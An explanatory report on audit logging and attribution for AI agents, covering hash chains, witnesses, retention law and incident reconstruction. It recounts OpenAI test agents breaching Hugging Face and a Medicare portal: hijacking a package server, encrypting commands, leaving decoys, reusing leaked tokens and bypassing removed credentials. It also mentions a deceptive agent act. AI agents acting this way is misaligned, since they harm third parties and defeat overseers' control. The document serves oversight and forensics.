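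The draft calls for a hash but doesn't mention a salt or key. A plain hash may be enough for a long, unpredictable conversation, but a tool result such as "no account found" is easy to guess, so its hash needs a salt or key.

Kühlewind and Birkholz note that even a registration with only a hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. If Ana's company normally registers a few records a night and suddenly registers 4,000 at three in the morning, an outsider might guess that something has gone wrong. Registering records in batches at fixed times would hide some of this, but each record would lack outside proof until its batch was registered.

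The identifiers that link records across companies reveal more. Like a token's `act` chain, they show another company how the agents divided the task, as well as the rough size of the workflow. The draft warns that such tracing data is already routinely used for account profiling and attacker reconnaissance. It suggests using a different identifier for each service, encrypting the shared identifier so that only an auditor can read it, or replacing the chain of agents with an opaque identifier at the company's boundary. All of these slow investigations. If the ticket service has only an opaque identifier, its staff have to ask Ana's company which agent opened the ticket.

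### How long the law requires companies to keep logs

The draft leaves rules on retention to a later document, but the EU's AI Act already sets a minimum for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the basic requirement that these systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. A draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has sections on the events to log for each purpose.

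Article 12 doesn't generally require the log to include prompts or results. Remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database, are an exception. They must be able to record the input data that led to a match, along with the period of use, the reference database and the people who verified the result. A company could perhaps keep the input data as an encrypted copy, but it can't omit the data.

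activeMind.legal's text of *Article 19* requires providers, which develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer, and other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change it. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

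These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first set of amendments to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026. The dates are now:

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
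| Systems that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An agent that diagnoses a payment fault probably isn't a high-risk system, so Ana's company may never have these duties for c-12. The company would probably have them if it used similar agents to screen job applicants.

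Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask the company to erase their data, with exceptions such as legal duties and legal claims. These rules still apply to the log after hashing. While Ana's company has the key, it can test whether a fingerprint belongs to `kim@example.com`, so the fingerprint is still personal data. The account number u-88 is also personal data, because the company can link it to Ana.

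Ana's company could therefore keep the audit records for a year, the fingerprint keys for six months and the encrypted copies for 30 days. The shorter periods fit the GDPR better because the content is more sensitive, and the audit records would still meet the AI Act's minimum retention period if it ever applies.

### Erasing content by deleting its key

On 2 January 2027, the key service deletes key ck-881. The encrypted copy of c-12's query becomes unreadable in the content store and in every backup, so nobody has to find and edit old backup files. The audit record for call-52 doesn't change and still shows the time, run, delegation and outcome. This matters if the log uses a hash chain, because editing an old record would break the fingerprints that follow it.

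The salt was inside the encrypted copy, so it becomes unreadable too, and nobody can use `content_hash` to test guesses about the query. If the hash were unsalted, or the salt were in the audit record, anyone could still check whether the query was about `kim@example.com`, even after the company had made the copy unreadable.

Deleting the key works only if no other copy survives, including in the key service's own backups. A regulator deciding whether this counts as erasure would probably ask for evidence that no copies remain. Deleting the key also doesn't affect copies that investigators have already decrypted, or the transcript on Ana's laptop.

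Claude Code's `retention_sweep` event records the retention period and how many transcripts the sweep deleted. It also counts some of the files the sweep failed to delete, although Anthropic warns that a count of zero doesn't prove that none remain. The sweep runs only when someone uses Claude Code, so if Ana leaves the company and her laptop goes unused, the transcript with her password stays on it.

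With one key per text, deleting a key can also erase too much. If a tool result contains details of 200 customers and one of them asks for erasure, deleting the key destroys the details of all 200. The company can instead decrypt the result, remove that customer's details and store the rest with a new key, salt and hash. It then needs an entry explaining why the new hash differs from the one in the original record.

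The key service should log every deletion with the key's identifier, the time and a reason such as "retention period ended". Otherwise an investigator who can't open content-881 won't know whether the key expired on schedule or someone destroyed it to hide the query. The service also needs a way to suspend deletion. If the customer complains on 20 December, the company has 13 days to put a hold on ck-881 before it loses the text of the query.

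## Where the record is written, and how gaps and edits are detected

All these records, including the key service's list of deletions, are only as reliable as the software that writes them and the people who control it. For Ana's ticket, that software could be the child agent, the runtime, a gateway or the ticket service.

### Four places to write the record

An agent could log its own work, for example by having its model call a logging tool after each step. Such an entry can include the child's purpose, which no other component has first-hand. But c-12's model gets all its other facts from text. It has a run number only if the runtime puts one in the prompt, and it gets the outcome of a call from the tool result. It may also fail to log a step, or a malicious line in the payment logs could cause it to log something false.

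The runtime starts the child, checks its scope and carries out its calls, so it has direct evidence of all three, but it has only the service's reply as evidence of what happens afterwards. If the ticket service returns "success" and then fails to save the ticket, the runtime's record is wrong. If the runtime keeps its record on Ana's laptop, she could edit it, and so could an agent with shell access under her account.

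A gateway usually runs on another machine under another team, so Ana can't reach its log. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway that checks both the agent's call to a tool and the tool's own call to the system behind it. The second check matters for Ana's ticket because a connector sits between the runtime and the ticket service. According to the announcement, a full investigation also needs the application's records to show the business outcome.

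Only the service can confirm that the ticket exists. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the service's record to reflect the request that arrived at its boundary, regardless of what the agent reported. Michael Schwartz, founder of the identity software company Gluu, goes further in a talk covered by Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*. He argues that a company that enforces its rules only at a gateway is trusting everything beyond it, and that each service should have its own policy engine and decision log. He accepts that people would then need better tools to handle the extra data.

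| Recorder | Child's identity | Permissions | Decision | Real effect | Who could falsify the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | As its prompt gives it | As its prompt gives them | As the runtime reports it | As the tool result describes it | The model, by mistake or under malicious instructions |
| Runtime | Yes | The scope it enforces | Its own | Only the service's reply | Whoever controls the machine |
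| Gateway | Only from a credential or header | The ones it checks | Its own | Only the service's reply | The gateway's operator |
| Service | Only from a credential or header | The ones it checks | Its own | Yes | The service's operator |

A company can't simply choose the recorder that is hardest to falsify. Suppose Ana's company puts a gateway in front of the database and the ticket service, while the payment logs are files on the machine where c-12 runs:

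| Event | Runtime | Gateway | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-12 starts | Yes | Only if it issues delegations | No |
| c-12 reads the payment logs | Yes | No | No |
| The runtime refuses the database read | Yes | No | No |
| Ana approves the read | Yes | No | No |
| c-12 reads the database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| c-12 opens the ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the six events appear only in the runtime's log, which is also the log Ana and her agents could most easily change. The company therefore needs the runtime's log for a complete record and the other logs to check it.

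### Keeping claims apart from observations

A runtime may want to include a few facts from the agent in its own record. It should keep them in a separate part of the entry. For the ticket, the entry might be:

```
recorder:         runtime
observed:
  run:            c-12
  call:           call-53
  operation:      tickets.create
  outcome:        success
  detector:       email address found
claimed_by_c-12:
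  purpose:        report_fault
  customer_data:  no
```

Here the child marked the ticket as having no customer data, while the runtime's detector found an email address in it. Both values come from fixed lists, so they can't contain the address itself. If the entry had a single field for customer data, one value would have replaced the other, and the reviewer would have lost either the warning about the address or the evidence that the child was wrong.

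Whether a fact is an observation or a claim depends on which component records it. The runtime can record as an observation that c-12 made the call, because it started c-12. A gateway that receives "c-12" in a header has only the runtime's claim, though it can verify a signed token. Each component therefore has to classify the fields in its own log, and the gateway should not copy the runtime's labels.

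Signing a claim doesn't make it an observation either. If c-12 falsely signs "customer_data: no", an auditor can show only that whoever held c-12's key made the statement. Alerts and access rules should therefore use the observed fields. Claims are still useful as leads, because a reviewer can investigate where they differ from those fields.

### Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, the user's side, the agent and the service each record their own behaviour, and an auditor joins the records later. In their example, someone asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request passed through the person's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and without linked records the person can't tell which one to blame.

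The draft proposes four types of record:

| Type | What it captures | In Ana's job |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals, refusals, and conversation between agents | Ana's request and her approval |
| Action | Calls to tools and services | The database read and the ticket |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | d-1 and d-2 |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions | The addition of `db.read` |

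A shared *audit context* links them. It travels with each request, in HTTP headers or inside the access token. With the header names that the draft suggests, the context for Ana's ticket might be:

```
Audit-Trace-ID:          job-1
Audit-Parent-ID:         call-53
Audit-Actor:             c-12
Audit-On-Behalf-Of:      u-88
Audit-Delegation-Chain:  u-88, p-7, c-12
Audit-Auth-State:        auth-3
```

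If the ticket service copies these values into its log, an auditor can search both companies' records for job-1. The parent identifier also helps the auditor find gaps. If the service's record refers to call-53 and Ana's company has no record of call-53, either the company lost a record or someone sent the service a false number.

The context can reveal more than a service needs, as can other identifiers that link records across companies. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can often establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

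The records go to an audit store that is separate from the agent because, according to the draft, an agent's record of itself can be useful telemetry but can't, on its own, settle a dispute with an outsider. The draft also permits each agent to run its own store and exchange records with the agents it deals with. This avoids a separate connection but requires more trust in each agent's operator.

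Two optional mechanisms provide stronger evidence. *Attestation* ties a record to the software and configuration that produced it, using anything from the recorder's own signature to evidence about the machine that an independent verifier has checked. A *transparency log* is an append-only register, often run by another party, that issues a receipt for each record. If the runtime on Ana's laptop had attested its record of the refusal, an auditor could check that the approved version of the runtime wrote it. A receipt would show that the record existed when the company registered it, so nobody could later deny that it existed or replace it unnoticed.

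The draft is unclear about who writes an action record. Its overview says the agent writes action records and the service writes "service records". But its list of four record types has no service record, and the list defines an action record as one made at the boundary where the action took effect, which for the ticket is the service. The ambiguity matters if the agent's and the service's accounts of an action differ. A `recorder` field in every record, like the one in the entry above, would remove it.

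Kühlewind and Birkholz also list cases that their architecture doesn't solve, including collusion among all the operators and a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary.

#### Standards status

None of this is a standard. The September version is an individual draft outside the formal publication streams of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expires on 11 March 2027. In May, Kühlewind (2026) used *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* to request a meeting on forming a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

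AUDIT had a "birds of a feather" session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a subject has enough support and a clear enough scope. The agenda set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter and ten for questions to the room, and it excluded presentations of solution drafts. Such a session can't create a working group or approve a standard, so the draft's record formats remain proposals.

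*Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, refers to at least four more that define chained or signed records of agents' actions. It states that chaining, signing and offline checking are not new. Because these formats compete, a company that adopts one now may have to convert its records later.

### A hash chain with three records

A hash chain makes edits visible without a transparency log. Each record includes the hash of the one before it:

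```
H1 = SHA-256(record 1)
H2 = SHA-256(H1 + record 2)
H3 = SHA-256(H2 + record 3)
```

With three records from c-12's run, and made-up hashes, the chain might be:

| | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:33:03, c-12 started | None | `7be2...` |
| 2 | 14:36:05, database read refused | `7be2...` | `c09f...` |
| 3 | 15:42:10, ticket created | `c09f...` | `41d8...` |

To check the chain, an auditor recomputes every hash from the start. The results for five kinds of change are:

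| Change | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|
| Record 2 now reads "allowed" | Yes. Its hash is no longer `c09f...`, which record 3 still contains |
| Records 2 and 3 have swapped places | Yes. The record after `7be2...` expects `c09f...` before it |
| Record 2 is gone and record 3 is unchanged | Yes, for the same reason |
| Record 2 is gone and record 3 has new hashes | No. The two remaining records form a valid chain |
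| Record 3 is gone | No. Records 1 and 2 were already a valid chain |

A longer chain gives little extra protection against rebuilding. A company that writes a million 600-byte records a day produces about 219 gigabytes a year, which a computer hashing 500 megabytes a second could process in about seven minutes. If the runtime signs each record with a secret key, an outsider can't rebuild the chain, but anyone at Ana's company with the key still can.

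A chain can also fail verification when nobody has tampered with it. *waxseal*, a software library for hash-chained logs, describes a production system that began hashing additional fields without recording which format version each row used. Every older row then failed verification. Each record should therefore contain its format version, so that the auditor's software can hash it the way it was originally hashed.

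### halo-record's outside witness

halo-record, the open-source package that logs redacted summaries in place of raw arguments, uses a hash chain of this kind. As Help Net Security explains, it writes each tool call, model call, data access or approval as one line of a file. Anyone with the file can check the chain, without a key or an account.

halo-record's own documentation warns that a chain can't show whether the log is complete, because its operator can delete a bad day and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all. To expose deletions, the package relies on a *witness*, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash.

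Suppose a witness does this every hour for the three-record chain:

| Time | Count | Latest hash |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 2 | `c09f...` |
| 16:00 | 3 | `41d8...` |

At 17:00 someone deletes the refusal and rebuilds the chain. The file now has two records, but the witness's 16:00 entry shows three. If the person adds a harmless record to restore the count, the third record's hash won't be `41d8...`. Because the entry includes the count, an auditor can still use it when the file has grown to 900 records, by comparing the third record's hash with the one in the entry.

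The witness can't detect a change to a record that it hasn't yet covered. Ana's approval, the database read and the ticket all fall between 15:38 and 15:43, so until 16:00 nothing outside the company would reveal an edit to those records. The company can shorten this period by contacting the witness more often, or straight after important records such as approvals. Because the witness has no copy of the records, it can show that one is missing but can't restore it. The company therefore needs a second copy controlled by different people.

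A witness that Ana's company runs itself would reassure the company but not its customers, since the same people could change both the log and the witness's numbers. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, plans to fund the work with a hosted witness service. He therefore has a commercial interest in this argument, though the argument follows from how the chain works. He says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

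#### One chain per child

Sub-agents complicate the chain because several can run at once. If they share one chain, a single writer has to put every record in order. Giving each sub-agent its own chain lets them write independently, but a whole chain could then disappear without breaking any other.

The runtime can tie the chains together through the parent's. When c-12 finishes, the runtime writes the child's final count and latest hash into p-7's chain:

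```
event:        agent_finished
run:          c-12
records:      7
latest_hash:  d3a6...
```

If someone later removes or shortens c-12's chain, it no longer matches this entry. The witness then needs to store only the count and latest hash for p-7's chain. This doesn't protect c-12's records until c-12 finishes, so a child that runs for hours should also have its count and hash copied at intervals.

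### What a transparency log adds

With a plain chain, an auditor needs every record up to the one being checked. A transparency log usually avoids this by arranging its hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To show that Ana's approval is among a million records, the log supplies about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The auditor combines them with the hash of the approval and checks that the result matches the final hash, without receiving anyone else's records.

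The log's operator could still give Ana's company one version of history and an auditor another, each with a valid tree. To detect this, outside parties have to compare what they received. In one IETF draft for a registry of agents' records, the registry isn't a trusted party. Independent witnesses check that each new signed tree is consistent with the last one, and publish their own signatures where the registry can't change them. For important cases, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several transparency services and comparing them.

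Traefik's gateway sends only fingerprints of the records to its transparency log, and the customer keeps the originals. According to Help Net Security, separately administered witnesses make a rewritten history detectable even if the operator controls both the log and its signing key. The gateway also keeps audit records on a separate path from debugging telemetry and doesn't sample them. If records were sampled before the system built the hash chain, the dropped records would leave no broken hash.

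### Finding records that are missing

Chains and witnesses protect a record only once it exists. A record may be missing for several reasons, each of which needs a different check: the call didn't pass through the gateway, the product emits no event for that kind of action, or the event was lost on its way to the audit store.

#### Lost exports

Telemetry software often holds entries in memory and sends them in batches, so a crash or a network fault can lose the latest ones. Sequence numbers expose most of these losses. The runtime gives each of c-12's entries the next number as the event happens, before any sampling or export:

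| Number | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:33:03 | c-12 started |
| 2 | 14:34:20 | Payment logs read |
| 3 | 14:36:05 | Database read refused |
| 4 | 15:38:20 | Approval by u-88 |
| 5 | 15:39:00 | Database read |
| 6 | 15:42:10 | Ticket created |
| 7 | 15:42:45 | c-12 finished, four calls attempted |

If the refusal is lost, the numbers jump from 2 to 4. If the last two entries are lost, the numbers from 1 to 5 have no gap, but the child has a start record and no end record. If all seven are lost, p-7's log still has call-31, which started a child, but there is no matching start record. For a long-running child, the runtime can also send a regular "still running" entry with the latest number, so that a loss can be noticed before the child ends.

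When the exporter detects that it has dropped entries, it should record how many and when. With a record such as "14 entries lost between 15:00 and 15:02", an investigator can see that the log is incomplete and avoid mistaking the gap for inactivity. Kühlewind and Birkholz apply the same principle to attestation, where a recorder can note that evidence about the machine was unavailable.

#### Events that a product doesn't emit

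Sequence numbers don't help detect a missing event if the runtime never created it, because the remaining events can still be numbered without a gap. For example, Claude Code produces no completion event for hooks that use an agent, and version 2.1.312 stopped sending the `safety_event` that identified the source of a rule.

The total in the end record can reveal such an omission if the runtime counts calls separately from the code that writes events. If c-12 attempted four calls and the log has entries for three, one kind of call may not be producing events. A company can also run a test job after every upgrade and in every mode its developers use. The job would start a child, make one call the policy allows and one it refuses, and then finish. If the refusal produces no entry in non-interactive mode, the company learns this before it needs the record.

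#### Calls outside the gateway

A gateway's log omits calls that go straight to the service, even if it records every call the gateway handles and is correctly numbered and witnessed. The company can make such calls less likely by giving the service's credentials only to the gateway, so that a connector with the wrong address fails instead of creating an unrecorded ticket. The company has to compare the gateway's log with the service's to find any calls that still bypassed the gateway.

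Suppose that on one day the ticket service recorded 212 tickets under the agents' credentials and the gateway recorded 210 successful calls to create one. The totals suggest two missing records, but the company has to match individual entries, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The matching might find 209 pairs, three tickets with no gateway entry and one gateway entry with no ticket:

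| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| A ticket with no gateway entry | The call bypassed the gateway, the gateway's entry was lost, or someone else used the credential |
| A gateway entry with no ticket | The service failed after replying, its log lost an entry, or the gateway's record is false |

The matching works best if the gateway gives each request a number and the service logs it. Without that number, the company has to match by time and operation. This is unreliable when several children open tickets in the same second or the two clocks are out of sync. It is also unreliable if agents use their owners' tokens, because tickets that Ana opens by hand would look like calls that bypassed the gateway.

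This comparison can't detect a missing record of a refusal, because a call that the runtime refuses never reaches the service. To check the record of c-12's refused first attempt to read the database, the company has to rely on the runtime's own numbering and on a witness that stored the chain's latest hash soon afterwards.

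## Reconstructing an incident from a log without content

Once Ana's company has checked its records for gaps and edits, it can use them to investigate. Suppose that on 20 December 2026, 17 days after the job, the customer complains that their email address is in a ticket on another firm's issue tracker. Someone has since wiped Ana's laptop and the transcripts on it, so the investigator starts with only the audit log.

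### Ana's job in one table

All times are UTC on 3 December, and version 14 of the policy applied throughout.

| Time | Run, delegation | Action | Decided by | Also recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:31:10 | p-7, d-1 | Ana's request | u-88 | Fingerprint `9c41...` |
| 14:33:02 | p-7, d-1 | Start a child (call-31) | Rule | `9c41...` |
| 14:33:03 | c-12, d-2 | Child starts | | Parent p-7, scope s-3, hash of its instructions, `9c41...` |
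| 14:34:20 | c-12, d-2 | Read payment logs | Rule | Email address found in result |
| 14:36:05 | c-12, d-2 | Read database (call-44), refused | Rule `child-db-read` | `approval_required`, `9c41...` |
| 15:38:20 | c-12, d-2 | One database read approved | u-88 | Answers the refusal, adds `db.read` |
| 15:39:00 | c-12, d-2 | Read database (call-52) | Ana's approval | Customer data, 212 bytes sent, 48,210 returned, `9c41...` |
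| 15:42:10 | c-12, d-2 | Create ticket (call-53) | Rule | Outside company, `ticket-token-7`, 640 bytes sent, email address found, child claimed no customer data |
| 15:42:45 | c-12, d-2 | Child finishes | | Four calls attempted |

### The investigator's questions

The child read the payment logs, tried and failed to read the database, succeeded an hour later, and then opened a ticket. The runtime counted four attempted calls and the table lists four, so none of the calls it counted are missing.

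*What could it have done?* Scope s-3 let the child read logs and create tickets. Ana's approval added `db.read` for one call. Call-52 used that approval, so by 15:42 the child had only its two original permissions. But when the investigator submits Ana's database password to the testing service, it returns `9c41...`, the fingerprint that is also on the child's opening prompt. The child therefore had a working password from the start, and only the runtime and the network boundary kept it from using the password without approval.

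*Who allowed it?* A rule refused the first database read, and Ana approved the second. Nobody reviewed the ticket, because the policy already let the child agent create tickets. Ana's approval did not cover the call that caused the leak, but a hurried reader might blame her because it is the only human decision after her request.

The sub-agent accessed the payment logs, customer data in the payments database and the issue tracker. The audit log doesn't identify the customers.

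*Which credential should the company revoke?* It can revoke `ticket-token-7` by its identifier without stopping the parent. The password has no identifier, so someone has to change it in the database. They should do this even if the child did nothing wrong, because both agents had the password in their prompts.

*Did data leave the organisation?* Yes, the issue tracker belongs to another firm, and the runtime's detector found an email address in what the child sent there. The ticket call sent only 640 bytes, so it can't have carried all 48,210 bytes from the database without extreme compression. To find out whose address it was, the investigator can open the ticket, which still exists.

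The table omits another way data can leave the company. If the company uses a hosted model, the provider also received the password and the log line with the address. A company that counts this as data leaving needs to record each model call, with the provider's name and the size of the request.

Metadata leaves two questions unanswered. The first is what text led the child to put the address in the ticket. The parent may have told it to name the affected customer, someone may have planted an instruction in the payment logs, or the child may have copied the line because it seemed useful. The table would be the same in all three cases. The hash of the instructions helps only if a copy of those instructions survives.

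The log also doesn't show what the database returned. The 48,210 bytes could be 200 failed payments or part of the full customer table. The encrypted copy of the query, which the company keeps until 2 January, would show what the child asked for but not the rows it received.

### The Hugging Face intrusion: which logs survived

Investigators faced the same questions on a much larger scale after the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test. They were separate runs, not a parent agent and its sub-agents, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another.

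Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later, fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

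The most useful log came from a sandbox that a customer of another company had rented, where the agents had worked. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with records from its own data processors and programming interface. In a passage quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its own infrastructure. Its own records could therefore have contained little about the first two days.

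Hugging Face used language models to analyze the log in hours, work that would usually take days. The models built a timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Commercial models had refused because the log was full of attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log within the company.

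Much of this work needed content. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face had to decipher them to learn what the commands did. A log of tool names, times and outcomes would have shown the number and pace of the actions, but probably not which were decoys and which were thefts. Even with the content, Hugging Face didn't know on 16 July which model was behind the intrusion.

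### How OpenAI found that it was the source

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to the cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone or something has taken control of an internal package server. They take it offline and keep its storage |
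| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity by the package server's accounts |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, based on a talk the company gave in August.

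On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

The connection was made 11 days after the first recovered action, a week after the last, and four days after the disclosure. It relied on matching identifiers (credentials, an account and a hostname) and required no prompts or model reasoning.

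#### Would attribution records have helped?

These records would have helped very little on Hugging Face's side. The agents used leaked tokens, which identify their owners rather than the agents using them, and an intruder doesn't supply an honest record of who delegated the work to it.

The two companies could perhaps have compared credentials sooner. Access tokens are usually long random strings, so even a plain hash of one is safe to share. If Hugging Face had published hashes of the abused tokens on 16 July, other companies could have searched for them. OpenAI would have found a match only if it had already been recording hashes of the credentials its agents handled.

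Inside OpenAI, separate credentials for each run would have helped more. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the package server. About 700 of them joined the attack. In May and June, the agents all used one shared credential. OpenAI removed it in early July, and the agents then found a route that, in Willison's account, needed no login. The server's log therefore could not have distinguished agents by credential in either period.

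Delegation records would not have shown most of how the agents organised themselves, because the agents assigned one another work through messages. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinator. No person or runtime had granted the coordinator that authority, so a gateway would have logged the 30 as unrelated runs of the same test.

Better attribution might not have changed the outcome of the June alert, since the responders already knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using the package server as a message board. They decided to let the test continue. According to OpenAI's report, the significance of the agents' messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July.

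### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

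The delay was therefore at least two months. It could include the time taken to notice the breach, to connect it to an agent, and then to call the government. Attribution records would mainly shorten the second step. If the portal had logged a credential issued to one run, the portal's operator could have asked OpenAI about that run directly, although a log can't make a company report what it knows.

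Records could at least show where delays occurred. An incident file should record the times of the agent's first action, the first alert, the first match between the incident and an agent run, and the first notice to the affected party. With those four times, the government could tell a slow investigation from a slow disclosure.

### Measuring how much of the chain a log recovers

*Auditable Agents* proposes two measures of attribution. Both use an action's true *responsibility chain*, which runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who triggered it. For Ana's ticket, leaving out the tools and services, the chain runs from c-12 to p-7 to Ana. The recovered part of the chain is the longest unbroken stretch, starting at c-12, that an auditor can read from the log.

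```
Attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions
Attribution chain depth  = sum of recovered lengths / all relevant actions
```

The five actions in Ana's job could be logged in three ways. The first log has every record in the table at the start of this section. The second has the run and Ana's name on each entry, but no parent or delegation. The third has only Ana's name.

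| Action | True chain | All records | Run and Ana | Ana only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the child | p-7, Ana | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Read the payment logs | c-12, p-7, Ana | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Read the database (refused) | c-12, p-7, Ana | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Read the database (approved) | c-12, p-7, Ana | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Open the ticket | c-12, p-7, Ana | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Completeness** | | 5/5 = 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0 |
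| **Chain depth** | | 14/5 = 2.8 | 6/5 = 1.2 | 0 |

In the log with runs and Ana's name, the chain for the ticket breaks after c-12 because p-7 is missing, so Ana's name doesn't count. The log with only her name scores zero, although it correctly identifies the person who has to answer for the work. The measures are therefore good for detecting missing agents, but not for scoring a log's overall usefulness.

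Chain depth also has to be compared with the maximum possible for the job. A depth of 2.8 is the maximum for Ana's job, but it would be poor for a job with chains of six. Calculating either measure requires knowing the true chain, which nobody does at the start of a real investigation. Ana's company could calculate both for a test job whose structure it already knows, such as the one it runs after each upgrade.

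Neither formula fits the Hugging Face case well. Each agent's chain could correctly link its run to the test and to the employee who started the test, which would give a completeness of 1, and still omit the agent that assigned the work. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a chain is too simple when several components jointly cause an outcome, and they suggest recovering a graph of which component's output influenced which action. For agents that communicate by messages, building this graph requires knowing which agent read which message, so a log without content would have to record every read.

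#### What the paper tested

The paper doesn't report either measure for a deployed system. Its evidence comes from three separate studies, all with the researchers' own tools.

The first study scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These findings don't measure logging, but the researchers argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That inference is plausible but indirect.

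The second tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible beside a model call that takes a second or more. But Aegis records only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation above it, so Ana's ticket would again lack its parent. It also stores the full arguments and output of each call, so its records would contain her password.

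The third tested a method, implicit execution tracing, that an auditor could use to identify agents after the logs are gone. It slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later test a text for the resulting patterns and estimate which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent.

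When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods' near-zero scores suggest that this measure is stricter than simple accuracy, but the result is still far too weak to assign blame. The method also identifies only who wrote a text, so if p-7 told c-12 to write the ticket, the wording would point to c-12.

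### Finding the responsible agent in full transcripts

METR's three investigators had about 1,300 full transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. To check whether any agents were missing, they used the transcripts to look for the action that wrote each of 100 random messages. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

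Matching a message to its author is fairly easy because the same text appears in both places, but working out who caused what was much harder. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and at 250 words a minute a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. It spent about $400,000 in computing credits over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript.

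Those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and one write-up didn't make clear that an agent's plainly deceptive act was deceptive. METR gives no overall error rate but says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can check by hand.

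Most of the "full" transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate those times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. An ordinary audit record includes the time of every call, which would have made the estimates unnecessary.

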